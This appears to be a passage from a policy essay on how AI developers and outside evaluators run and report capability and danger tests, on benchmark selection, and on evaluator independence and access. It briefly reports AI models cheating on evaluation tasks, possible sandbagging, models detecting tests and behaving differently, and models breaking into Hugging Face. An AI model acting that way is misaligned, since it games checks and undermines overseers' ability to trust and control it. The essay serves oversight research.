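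The comparable evidence is mixed. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with both single and repeated attempts on SRE-Bench, a danger-related test in which a model has to work out how a program functions without seeing its source code. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post relaying OpenAI's figures, reports that Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks on the first attempt and 99.2% within four. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% on the first attempt and 68.7% within four. If Sol's chance of success had been 55.9% on every task and its attempts had been independent, it would have solved about 96% within four, so many of its failures must have been on tasks that it could rarely or never solve.

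OpenAI ran its highest-scoring cyber tests without the safeguards that customers get, according to noze. In the results table of Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, by contrast, the product benchmark scores for the company's recent models come from versions with safeguards on unless otherwise noted. Safeguards can only lower a score if they make the model refuse part of a task, which is unlikely for most office work. Still, on this one setting, OpenAI's danger tests gave the model a better chance of a high score than Anthropic's product benchmarks did.

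OpenAI also doesn't appear to have held Astra back by limiting its running time in danger tests. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI advertises a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of ordinary computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task. In the tests for the Critical cyber level, Astra had at least 29 hours to attack a browser. The two times aren't directly comparable, because breaking into a browser is much harder than filling in a form, but a developer hoping for a low danger score could have stopped the test far sooner.

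OpenAI was less consistent in how it presented one result. The same announcement lists Astra's 100% on ExploitBench as an achievement, although OpenAI had distrusted that score in its safety assessment because Astra might have seen the flaws in training. Astra got 39.0% on a version of the benchmark dated June to August 2026, according to noze. OpenAI had good reason to discount the 100% score as evidence of danger, and the same reason should have made it cautious about promoting it. This fits the pattern of accepting welcome results more easily than unwelcome ones. The inconsistency did not affect the verdict, since OpenAI ran harder tests and rated the model Critical.

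Anthropic evidently tried more than one effort level to find the best one for a test on which it wanted to do well. The test was Vending-Bench, a simulation of running a vending machine business, and the effort level is a setting that controls how much effort Claude puts into a task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 first said that Fable 5 did best at "max" effort, but Anthropic corrected this to "high" in June 2026. The highest setting doesn't always give the highest score, so a tester who runs a danger test only at maximum effort may still understate what the model can do.

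The time developers give models for showpiece projects is another way to judge whether a danger test ran long enough. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model wrote a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. If a danger test of similar difficulty stopped after two hours, a low score would be weak evidence that the model lacked the ability.

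Google reported the dangerous capability tests for Gemini 3 Pro in a separate document on its Frontier Safety Framework, its policy for severe risks. Readers therefore have to compare two documents, which makes a difference in settings easier to miss, though separate reports aren't less honest.

Corrections are another way to look for bias. If developers check welcome scores less carefully than unwelcome ones, they should correct scores that are too low more often on product benchmarks, where a low score is unwelcome, than on danger tests, where it is welcome. OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, the set of medical conversations, nearly three weeks after release because it had misconfigured the tests. By the end of September, the card's change log listed no corrected scores for the danger tests. One correction is far too few to establish a pattern, but anyone could count the corrections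 in such logs across companies and releases.

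## Does the developer's choice of benchmarks change the picture?

A developer can make a model look better or worse without misreporting any scores. It can change how it runs a test, as Google DeepMind did when it allowed one attempt and later several, or it can choose which test results to publish. Selective reporting is harder for outsiders to catch because they can rerun every published test and get the same score.

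The best evidence on how much the choice of benchmarks matters comes from the US government's tests of Chinese models. These tests mostly measure general performance, and hacking is one of several subjects, so they provide only indirect evidence about dangerous capabilities.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro on two sets of benchmarks

In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the US Commerce Department, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's technical report, the model looked about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. On CAISI's benchmarks, it did about as well as GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

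CAISI says it committed to its overall set of benchmarks in advance and did not pick them based on results. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved.

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 285 difficult capture-the-flag tasks | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| PortBench | rewriting a program in another language | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
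| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | abstract reasoning puzzles | 79 | 63 | no score | 46 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | software repair | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| FrontierScience | expert scientific reasoning | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | graduate-level science questions | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | competition mathematics | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 | competition mathematics | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
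| SMT 2025 | competition mathematics | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks, FrontierScience and the three mathematics tests. A report with accurate scores would show DeepSeek ahead by an average of 2.5 points if it included only those four, and behind by an average of 10.6 points if it included only the other five.

The six-month difference doesn't prove that DeepSeek hid its bad results. CAISI built PortBench and keeps it private, so DeepSeek couldn't have reported a score on it. DeepSeek also ran the tests in its own report, while CAISI ran the others, so some of the difference may come from how each of them ran the tests rather than from the choice of benchmarks.

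A simpler explanation for much of the gap is that several of the benchmarks are nearly saturated. GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller and cheaper model, by only 9 points on GPQA-Diamond but by 37 on PortBench. DeepSeek's scores are close to GPT-5.4 mini's on all eight tests that both took. DeepSeek fell from 74% on SWE-Bench Verified to 44% on PortBench, but GPT-5.4 mini fell just as far, so the drop isn't good evidence that DeepSeek trained on the public test. A developer that publishes results mainly on saturated benchmarks will, intentionally or not, make its model look close to the best ones.

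### How CAISI turns nine scores into eight months

CAISI combines the benchmarks with item response theory, which psychologists developed to analyse exams. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. Model i has an ability θᵢ, task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

If ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. It approaches 100% as ability rises above difficulty and zero as ability falls below it. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then converts the abilities to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten.

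DeepSeek V4 Pro got 800 points on this scale, Opus 4.6 got 999 and GPT-5.5 got 1260. The 199 points between DeepSeek and Opus multiply the odds by

10^(199 ÷ 400) ≈ 3.1

On a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, Opus would succeed about 76% of the time (odds of 3.1 to 1) and GPT-5.5 about 93%. CAISI then plots each model's ability against its release date to find how much earlier the leading US models had reached DeepSeek's level.

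The result depends on how CAISI weights the subjects. It counts its five subjects equally, and the benchmarks within each subject equally, so the one abstract reasoning test in the table above counts as much as all three mathematics tests together. In a rough calculation with plain averages, DeepSeek trails Opus 4.6 by 4.8 points if all nine benchmarks count equally, and by 7.7 with CAISI's weights. CAISI's weights are reasonable, since three similar mathematics tests shouldn't outweigh everything else, but an evaluator could fix its benchmarks in advance and still influence the result by choosing the weights.

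The model also gives each AI system a single ability score. A system that is excellent at mathematics and mediocre at hacking gets a score in between, which is a poor guide to the danger from hacking. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* uses a version that also estimates how informative each question is, and applies it to more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks. CAISI chose the simpler version because it is easy to understand and predicts results well.

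### Eight developers on the same questions

Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks on new models, checked whether developers accurately report their scores on a given benchmark. It took one leading model from each of eight developers and compared its published GPQA-Diamond score with the score from Epoch AI's own runs.

| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Difference (points) |
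|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. Mistral hadn't published a score, so Epoch AI used one from a third party that Mistral had endorsed. Of the seven developers that reported their own scores, six reported a higher score than Epoch AI measured. The seven developers' scores were 1.1 points higher than Epoch AI's on average. Chance could easily produce a difference that small, but so could a slight tendency among developers to round in their own favour.

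The test also can't detect small exaggerations. Epoch AI's standard errors range from 2 to 3.2 points, so a published score would have to be about 4 to 6 points too high for the difference to be statistically significant. Epoch AI adds that the result may not carry over to other benchmarks.

Testers have few choices to make when running GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 multiple-choice questions with fixed answers. The main choice is how to word the prompt. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and sampling settings on OpenAI's gpt-oss, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and repeated runs with the same settings varied about as much.

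Agent tests leave the evaluator many more choices. On SWE-Bench Verified, Epoch AI reports that changing only the scaffold changes scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model. The software interface used to connect to a model can matter too. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports a 23-point difference on one agent test between its own interface and the standard one that outsiders often use. A developer knows which interface works best, so an honest outsider may get a lower score just by connecting in the usual way.

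Developers can also use more compute in their own tests. Mowshowitz notes in *On Kimi K3* that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi K3, ran all of the model's benchmarks at maximum effort, typically with many more tokens than Anthropic's and OpenAI's models use in similar tests.

Epoch AI's and CAISI's results are consistent. Developers seem to report accurately on a fixed set of questions, and the room for bias is in which tests they pick and how they set up agent tests. Accurate reporting on GPQA-Diamond doesn't prove honesty, because anyone with access to a model can rerun the test cheaply, and a developer that inflated its score would soon be caught.

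### Is CAISI a fair judge?

CAISI is part of the U.S. government, which is competing with China over AI. The 2025 announcement of its first DeepSeek evaluation included a promise that the Commerce Department would "ensure continued U.S. leadership in AI". NIST, the standards institute that houses the centre, now calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The centre's listed duties include assessing "adversary" systems and helping to ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards. This mission gives CAISI an incentive to find Chinese models weak, while DeepSeek has the opposite incentive when it evaluates its own model.

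The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says that CAISI likely has a political agenda, and contrasts CAISI's chart with an index from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. The chart shows the gap between US and Chinese models widening, while the index shows it holding fairly steady. This disagreement about the trend doesn't show that the eight-month figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro was wrong.

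Critics can also object that outsiders can't check PortBench, one of the tests on which DeepSeek did worst, because its tasks are kept private to keep them out of training data. The objection is weaker for ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles belong to the ARC Prize Foundation rather than CAISI, and for CTF-Archive, which CAISI was describing as public by July. But the CTF-Archive result is weak in another way, because CAISI ran DeepSeek on only some of the tasks and used its statistical model to estimate the rest.

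CAISI's main defence is that it gave every model the same scaffold and the same budget. It also used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond to rule out errors in how it ran the model. The reproduction is good evidence that the model worked properly on CAISI's machines, but it provides little evidence about the agent tests, where CAISI used a plain ReAct loop. Epoch AI finds that the choice of scaffold matters most for weaker models, so giving every model the same basic scaffold may have held DeepSeek back more than its rivals.

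The budgets look small as well: 1 million "weighted" tokens for PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, and half that for SWE-Bench Verified. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) explains the weighting:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

An agent reprocesses its history at every step, so total input grows quickly. If the model writes 200,000 tokens in an attempt and processes 20 million input tokens, of which 1 million are new, the attempt counts as 830,000 weighted tokens. The limit is therefore looser than it sounds, but a long hacking task could still exceed it.

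Tests by the UK's AISI suggest that the token budget wasn't the main reason for DeepSeek's poor hacking results. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt, did about as well on short hacking tasks as Opus 4.5, which was five months older. DeepSeek still matched Opus 4.5 when AISI raised the limit to 50 million tokens and used more tasks. On The Last Ones, a simulated company network, it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older, even with 100 million tokens.

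A second government found a similar gap with larger budgets, though the gap was somewhat smaller on the short tasks. AISI acknowledges that it probably underestimated open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to elicit their capabilities. It also works with CAISI and belongs to an allied government, so Chinese developers may not regard it as neutral.

Comparing models at equal token budgets also ignores price, which matters when assessing danger. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, a 100-million-token run on The Last Ones costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker with a fixed amount of money could therefore make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for each one with Opus.

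### Do other Chinese models show the same pattern?

CAISI had found something similar in late 2025 with Kimi K2 Thinking. According to CAISI, the model scored 89.3% on a general knowledge test, just behind GPT-5's 89.8%. On the Cybench hacking tasks, it scored 40.0%, while GPT-5 scored 73.5%. Cybench is public, so CAISI's use of private tests can't explain that gap.

GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, is a closer parallel to DeepSeek. Z.ai said its coding ability lay roughly between those of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but measured it at 41.7% on PortBench, a held-out agent test, against 60.7% for Opus 4.8. On GPQA-Diamond, a public question set, the two were level, at 91.4% and 90.9%. Of these two tests, again only the held-out one showed a large gap.

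In some ways CAISI made an effort to be fair to GLM-5.2. It reproduced Z.ai's scores on two benchmarks, and it ran the mathematics tests with a prompt that Z.ai had supplied, without which scores were 5–10% lower. It also no longer listed ARC-AGI-2, the test on which DeepSeek had trailed Opus 4.6 by the most, and added the public test ExploitBench. An evaluator that changes its tests between reports could favour one side, but the removal of ARC-AGI-2 suggests that CAISI was not choosing tests to make Chinese models look bad.

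CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, a model about six months older, overall, and matched Opus 4.6, about four months older, in hacking. Both lags are shorter than DeepSeek's eight-month lag, so CAISI was willing to publish results that made a Chinese model look closer to the leaders.

In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 did not run code of its choice on the target in any of 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models, although it finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

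### Would developers choose danger tests the same way?

All of this evidence concerns developers that wanted high scores. A developer that wants to show its model is safe may prefer low scores and leave out the tests on which the model did best. An outsider who ran a broader set of tests would then find more ability than the developer had reported. CAISI found the opposite with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was weaker at hacking than its published scores in other subjects suggested.

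The evidence that developers accurately report results on fixed question sets may not apply to danger tests either. If developers are accurate because anyone can check their results, they have less reason to be accurate on danger tests, where the questions are often secret and outsiders may have no access to a version of the model without refusals. Selective reporting can still mislead on these tests, because leaving out half of the results can reverse a comparison, whichever answer the developer wants.

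Z.ai's example shows that we can't assume whether a developer would prefer high or low scores. It published no hacking results for GLM-5.2, but two months later it advertised them for GLM-5.3. Its description of the newer model, *GLM-5.3*, lists "Emergent Cyber Capability" among the improvements. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that Z.ai gave the model's score for finding flaws as 84.5%, just ahead of Mythos 5's 83.8%. Z.ai also published a less flattering result on ExploitBench, where GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. It presented the same ability as a hazard too. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed the public release of the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls.

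Anthropic, a competitor, supported Z.ai's claim. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by its researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), found that GLM-5.3 was strong at building complete attacks without human help. Anthropic would gain nothing commercially from praising a rival's model, but it does benefit from the paper's other finding, that Z.ai had released the model without meaningful safeguards.

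### The biology test that Anthropic had set aside

Anthropic's use of LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions, is the best-documented example of a questionable benchmark choice in dangerous capability evaluations. Stein-Perlman pointed out that the company cited LAB-Bench in its Claude 4 report without repeating its earlier warning that the test could no longer rule out dangerous capabilities.

The LAB-Bench score may be accurate, but someone who read only the Claude 4 report would have counted it as evidence of safety, and would have given it almost no weight if they had known about the warning. A model that hasn't passed the threshold on a saturated test is usually close to it, so even a small shortfall in elicitation can make the rule-out claim false.

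Anthropic may have based its conclusion on other tests and listed LAB-Bench only for completeness, or a different team may have written the second report. A single omission isn't enough to tell whether one of these explanations is right or the judgement was motivated. It does show that developers choose what to tell readers about each test as well as which tests to run.

Dropping a saturated test would have caused a different problem, because a developer that replaces every test its model passes with a harder one will keep finding that the model falls short. The replacement is justified if the new test is closer to what an attacker would have to do, and readers need the developer's reasons to judge whether it is.

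The choice of benchmarks is especially awkward in biology. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* looked at eight companies and found that they most often reported publicly described benchmarks, all of which had saturated rapidly. Outsiders knew very little about the quality of most of the other tests. A developer can therefore cite public tests that no longer separate safe models from dangerous ones, or tests that few outsiders can judge.

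Anthropic's more recent biology assessments rely less on question sets. For Mythos 5.1, the company depended mostly on experts who judged how well the model could plan and advise on weapons work. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the published evidence, objects that there may have been fewer than ten of these experts, and only three for chemical weapons. The reviewers also found no new automated test for the relevant threshold since May 2026, and suspect that a limit of 1 million tokens held the model back on a task that involved designing RNA sequences. They still agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.1 probably hadn't reached the threshold.

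## What makes an outside evaluator independent?

The outside reviewers of Anthropic's biology tests had to work from what the company had published. Evaluators who test a model themselves can learn more, but before release they need the developer's permission, which usually comes with conditions.

An evaluator's independence depends on who pays it, who chooses the tests and who controls access to the model. It also depends on whether the developer can edit or block the report, and whether the evaluator needs the developer's goodwill to get its next assignment. An evaluator can be independent in some of these ways but not others. For example, a nonprofit can turn down a developer's money and still need its approval to publish, while a paid contractor might choose every test itself.

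### Who pays

METR accepts no payment for evaluating models or reviewing developers' risk assessments, but it does accept free tokens and access to models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

The tokens for a single evaluation probably aren't worth much. In November 2025 METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for programming, on 170 tasks with up to 32 million tokens per attempt. At $10 an attempt, roughly what AISI paid for long hacking attempts, six attempts at every task would cost about $10,000. Access before release is worth more to METR, because only the developer can provide it.

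Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic pays Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic. When it announced the arrangement, Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better. If several developers paid into a common fund and someone else chose the evaluators, no single developer could punish a harsh report by ending a contract.

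The British government funds AISI, so developers can't reward or punish it with money. But a government may have its own stake in the result, as the US government does when CAISI tests Chinese models.

Nonprofits that refuse developers' money still need other funding. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, objects that many evaluators depend on billionaires and charitable foundations with ties to the AI industry, and that staff move between evaluators and AI companies. A follow-up, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations written by the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. According to Bak-Coleman, the standard lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and its employment check doesn't cover recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers. Such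 ties give an evaluator a reason to be lenient, but they don't show that anyone changed a finding.

### Who chooses the tests

METR chose its own tests for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, mostly from task sets it had built. It also decided how to score 14 attempts in which the model had cheated. Counting them as failures lowered its estimate of the model's time horizon at a 50% success rate from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes. An evaluator that had to accept the developer's scoring rules could have reached a very different estimate.

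But OpenAI influenced the test. METR had to access the model through an interface that couldn't generate several replies at once, so its scaffold used more tokens per action. METR made up for this by raising the token budget to the highest it had ever used.

METR also relied on assurances from OpenAI that nobody had artificially suppressed the model's relevant capabilities, and that OpenAI had shared any elicitation technique known to improve performance drastically. METR couldn't test these claims and assumed they were true. If OpenAI had withheld a much better scaffold, METR's tests might not have revealed it. METR tried OpenAI's Codex scaffold, which seemed to do worse than METR's, but it couldn't run the two on exactly the same tasks.

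Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has less freedom in a six-week project at OpenAI that starts in early December 2026. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will review a selection of OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception, and can run some of their own. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

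A tester who waits for the public release can choose any test, but the model's safeguards are on, and usage limits may allow too few attempts for a reliable result.

### Three levels of access

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose three levels of access. Each level combines what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them and how long they have. The second and third levels also include everything from the level before.

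| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Send prompts to the model, including a helpful-only version, with filters off and its reasoning visible | Topics in the training data, the model's instructions and tools, basic statements about internal tests, details of safeguards | At least 20 |
| AL2 (grey-box) | Fine-tune the model on the evaluator's own data, and see how likely the model was to choose each word | How the developer ran its own tests, and settings it hasn't published | At least 20 |
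| AL3 (white-box) | See and change the model's internal activity, and control how fine-tuning works | Full internal test reports and transcripts, a breakdown of the training data, the design of the developer's scaffold | More than 20 |

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues suggest the lowest level for minor updates and the middle level for models significantly more capable than their predecessors. The highest level might suit a model whose release depends on the results.

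With black-box access, evaluators can only send prompts and read the replies. They can't try every prompt, so the result depends heavily on which elicitation techniques they use. At the middle level of access, they can fine-tune the model, which is a stronger check on a low score than prompting alone.

Seeing the probability of each word also makes rare successes easier to find. If a model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question 10% of the time, an evaluator might ask ten times and never see it. An evaluator who can see the probabilities can find that 10% chance with a single query, at least if the model answers without reasoning first.

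At the highest level of access, evaluators can look inside the model for abilities that don't appear in its answers. Apollo Research (2026), which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, argues that evaluators need this access because models increasingly detect tests and may behave differently during them. These methods have worked on open models, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues report that, as of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried them with full access to a closed one.

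Time matters as much as access. In three weeks or less, evaluators can run existing tests and try basic prompts, but they usually can't build a scaffold for the new model or rerun tests that failed. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers treats a minimum of 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. Developers have often given much less. AISI and the nonprofit Apollo had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so AISI's public funding did not get it more time.

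METR's work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also fell short of the lowest level. METR got access to an early version on November 4, 2025. On November 11, it learned that a version it had received on November 7 was the final one. On November 12, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the results and said that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on November 14.

Evaluators also need to keep their tests secret. AISI has asked for guarantees that developers won't log its tests, since a developer that keeps the questions could end up training its next model on them. METR could see GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's reasoning only through a connection without such a guarantee, so it had to let OpenAI keep a record of the runs it checked for signs of sandbagging.

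By June 2026, METR's access had improved. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received a version without safeguards, the model's raw reasoning and a guide to setting up the Codex scaffold.

Developers have reasons to limit access. An evaluator who can fine-tune a model or see its word probabilities may learn how the developer built it, and a leak could help competitors or criminals. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues think developers can manage most of this risk by keeping the model on their own servers and using confidentiality agreements, and that the middle level of access is already feasible.

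### Who can block the report

METR warns at the start of its reports on both OpenAI models that it did the work under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what it published.

According to a footnote in METR's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report, METR and OpenAI informally understood that OpenAI would review the report for confidential information, not to approve conclusions about risk. METR says it didn't change its conclusions or tone because of the review. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

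Under these terms, better access gave OpenAI more control over the report. METR could freely publish results from any access that had since become public, but it needed approval for conclusions based on OpenAI's confidential answers. An evaluator often needs such answers to rule out a dangerous capability, for example to find out whether the developer has a better way of eliciting it.

METR defends the arrangement as a good way to try out methods before anyone sets up formal oversight. It also thinks developers can reasonably check reports for trade secrets. If they couldn't, they would probably share less.

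Evidence from drug trials suggests that control over publication may matter more than payment. In Oostrom's data, unpublished trials accounted for most of the sponsors' advantage. A developer with a veto over publication could have a similar effect by blocking the least welcome reports, without changing the text of any report. There is no sign that OpenAI did this to METR, but outsiders would have trouble detecting it.

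Transluce negotiated different terms. It has editorial control over its report and can say publicly if OpenAI's redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version. But Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Those may be OpenAI's most capable models, and outsiders have no other way to learn about them.

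A tester who works after release with an ordinary account needs no approval to publish.

### The September 2026 commitments

Until 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested models remotely, through the same kind of interface that software companies use. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to having a team of embedded evaluators with ongoing access like an employee's. He compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on September 12. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

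*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation GovAI, describes two small earlier trials. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into Hugging Face. The investigators couldn't question the model involved or see the relevant infrastructure data directly, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

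The Hugging Face incident strengthened the case for embedding evaluators. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

On September 18, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and staff of METR, SecureBio and Transluce, all signing in a personal capacity. The letter sets five conditions:

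- AI companies must not own or govern their evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings. Evaluators must keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest.
- Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them say publicly where they disagree.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and terms. Companies may redact reports only for a limited time and only to protect interests such as trade secrets, privacy and security.
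- Companies must not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and evaluators need funding that would survive such findings.
- Evaluators should have the same access as a company's own highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data about customers and other outsiders.

The first condition allows a developer to pay an evaluator, as Anthropic pays Accenture, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. A large consultancy could find the rule against other significant business harder to meet, since such firms often do many kinds of work for the same client. Under the letter's terms, an evaluator would have more freedom to publish than METR had in its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, where OpenAI could have blocked conclusions that relied on any non-public information.

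GovAI's paper goes into more practical detail. It divides the design of an embedded assessment into seven questions and recommends an answer to each.

| Question | GovAI's recommendation |
|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | At least the monitoring of internal AI agents, the limits on what those agents can do, and whether models behave as intended |
| How do they get information? | Through the same systems, staff and documents as employees who do similar work |
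| How long do they stay? | Continuously |
| When do they investigate? | All the time, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What are the terms? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection, agreed in advance |
| What do they publish? | A detailed report at least every three months |
| Who hears about serious problems? | A senior employee, then the board or another oversight body, and eventually a government body if those fail |

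GovAI would also require a developer to explain any refusal to give evaluators access. The developer could redact sensitive information, but the evaluators would say whether the redactions affected the report's conclusions.

In October, Anthropic let a METR team in. Anthropic said it was also in early discussions with other organisations, including Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named four assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

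These arrangements fall short of Altman's pledge. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must also approve the Transluce staff who take part, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the project and considers the four partners credible, but thinks OpenAI appears to be retreating from the pledge.

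Apollo's and Transluce's projects are mainly about whether models behave as intended and whether OpenAI would notice if they didn't. Neither project will test for dangerous capabilities such as help with biological weapons. An embedded evaluator could also check whether a developer had left runs with unwelcome results out of a system card, or used a better scaffold for its product benchmarks than for its dangerous capability tests.

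### Is access enough?

Some critics doubt that giving evaluators access will achieve much. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make sure evaluation results are useful. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, published in the online law and policy journal Just Security, Aswad (2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight.

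To check a rule-out claim, an outside evaluator needs access and also the time, staff and computing power to run new tests. An evaluator could read every internal document and interview every tester and still not know whether a better scaffold would bring out a dangerous ability, because finding out requires trying one.

Evaluators share some of these worries. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that embedding "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. Apollo proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims. For example, if a developer claimed that its model scored below a threshold, an evaluator could try to push the score above it.

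Even a well-designed test leaves the evaluator dependent on the company. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. Bank supervisors, by contrast, get their authority from the law. Gyges also cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such close ties to a client would probably have to withdraw.

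One reader of the LessWrong essay *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* replies that expertise is rare, so some movement between companies and evaluators is inevitable, and that critics would do better to look at specific decisions than at who knows whom. The reader takes more seriously the objection that evaluators may keep quiet because they fear losing access to models. Bak-Coleman likewise argues that AEF-1 can't stop a company from using future access to influence a current evaluation. Evaluators know that the company can choose someone else next time, so it can influence them without making a threat.

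METR's record offers some evidence against this fear. In March 2026 a METR employee found several previously unknown weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring, and seven months later Anthropic gave METR much deeper access. But a company can fix such weaknesses and be grateful to the person who found them. A finding that its new model was too dangerous to release would hurt it far more, so the case doesn't show how a company would treat an evaluator who reported one.

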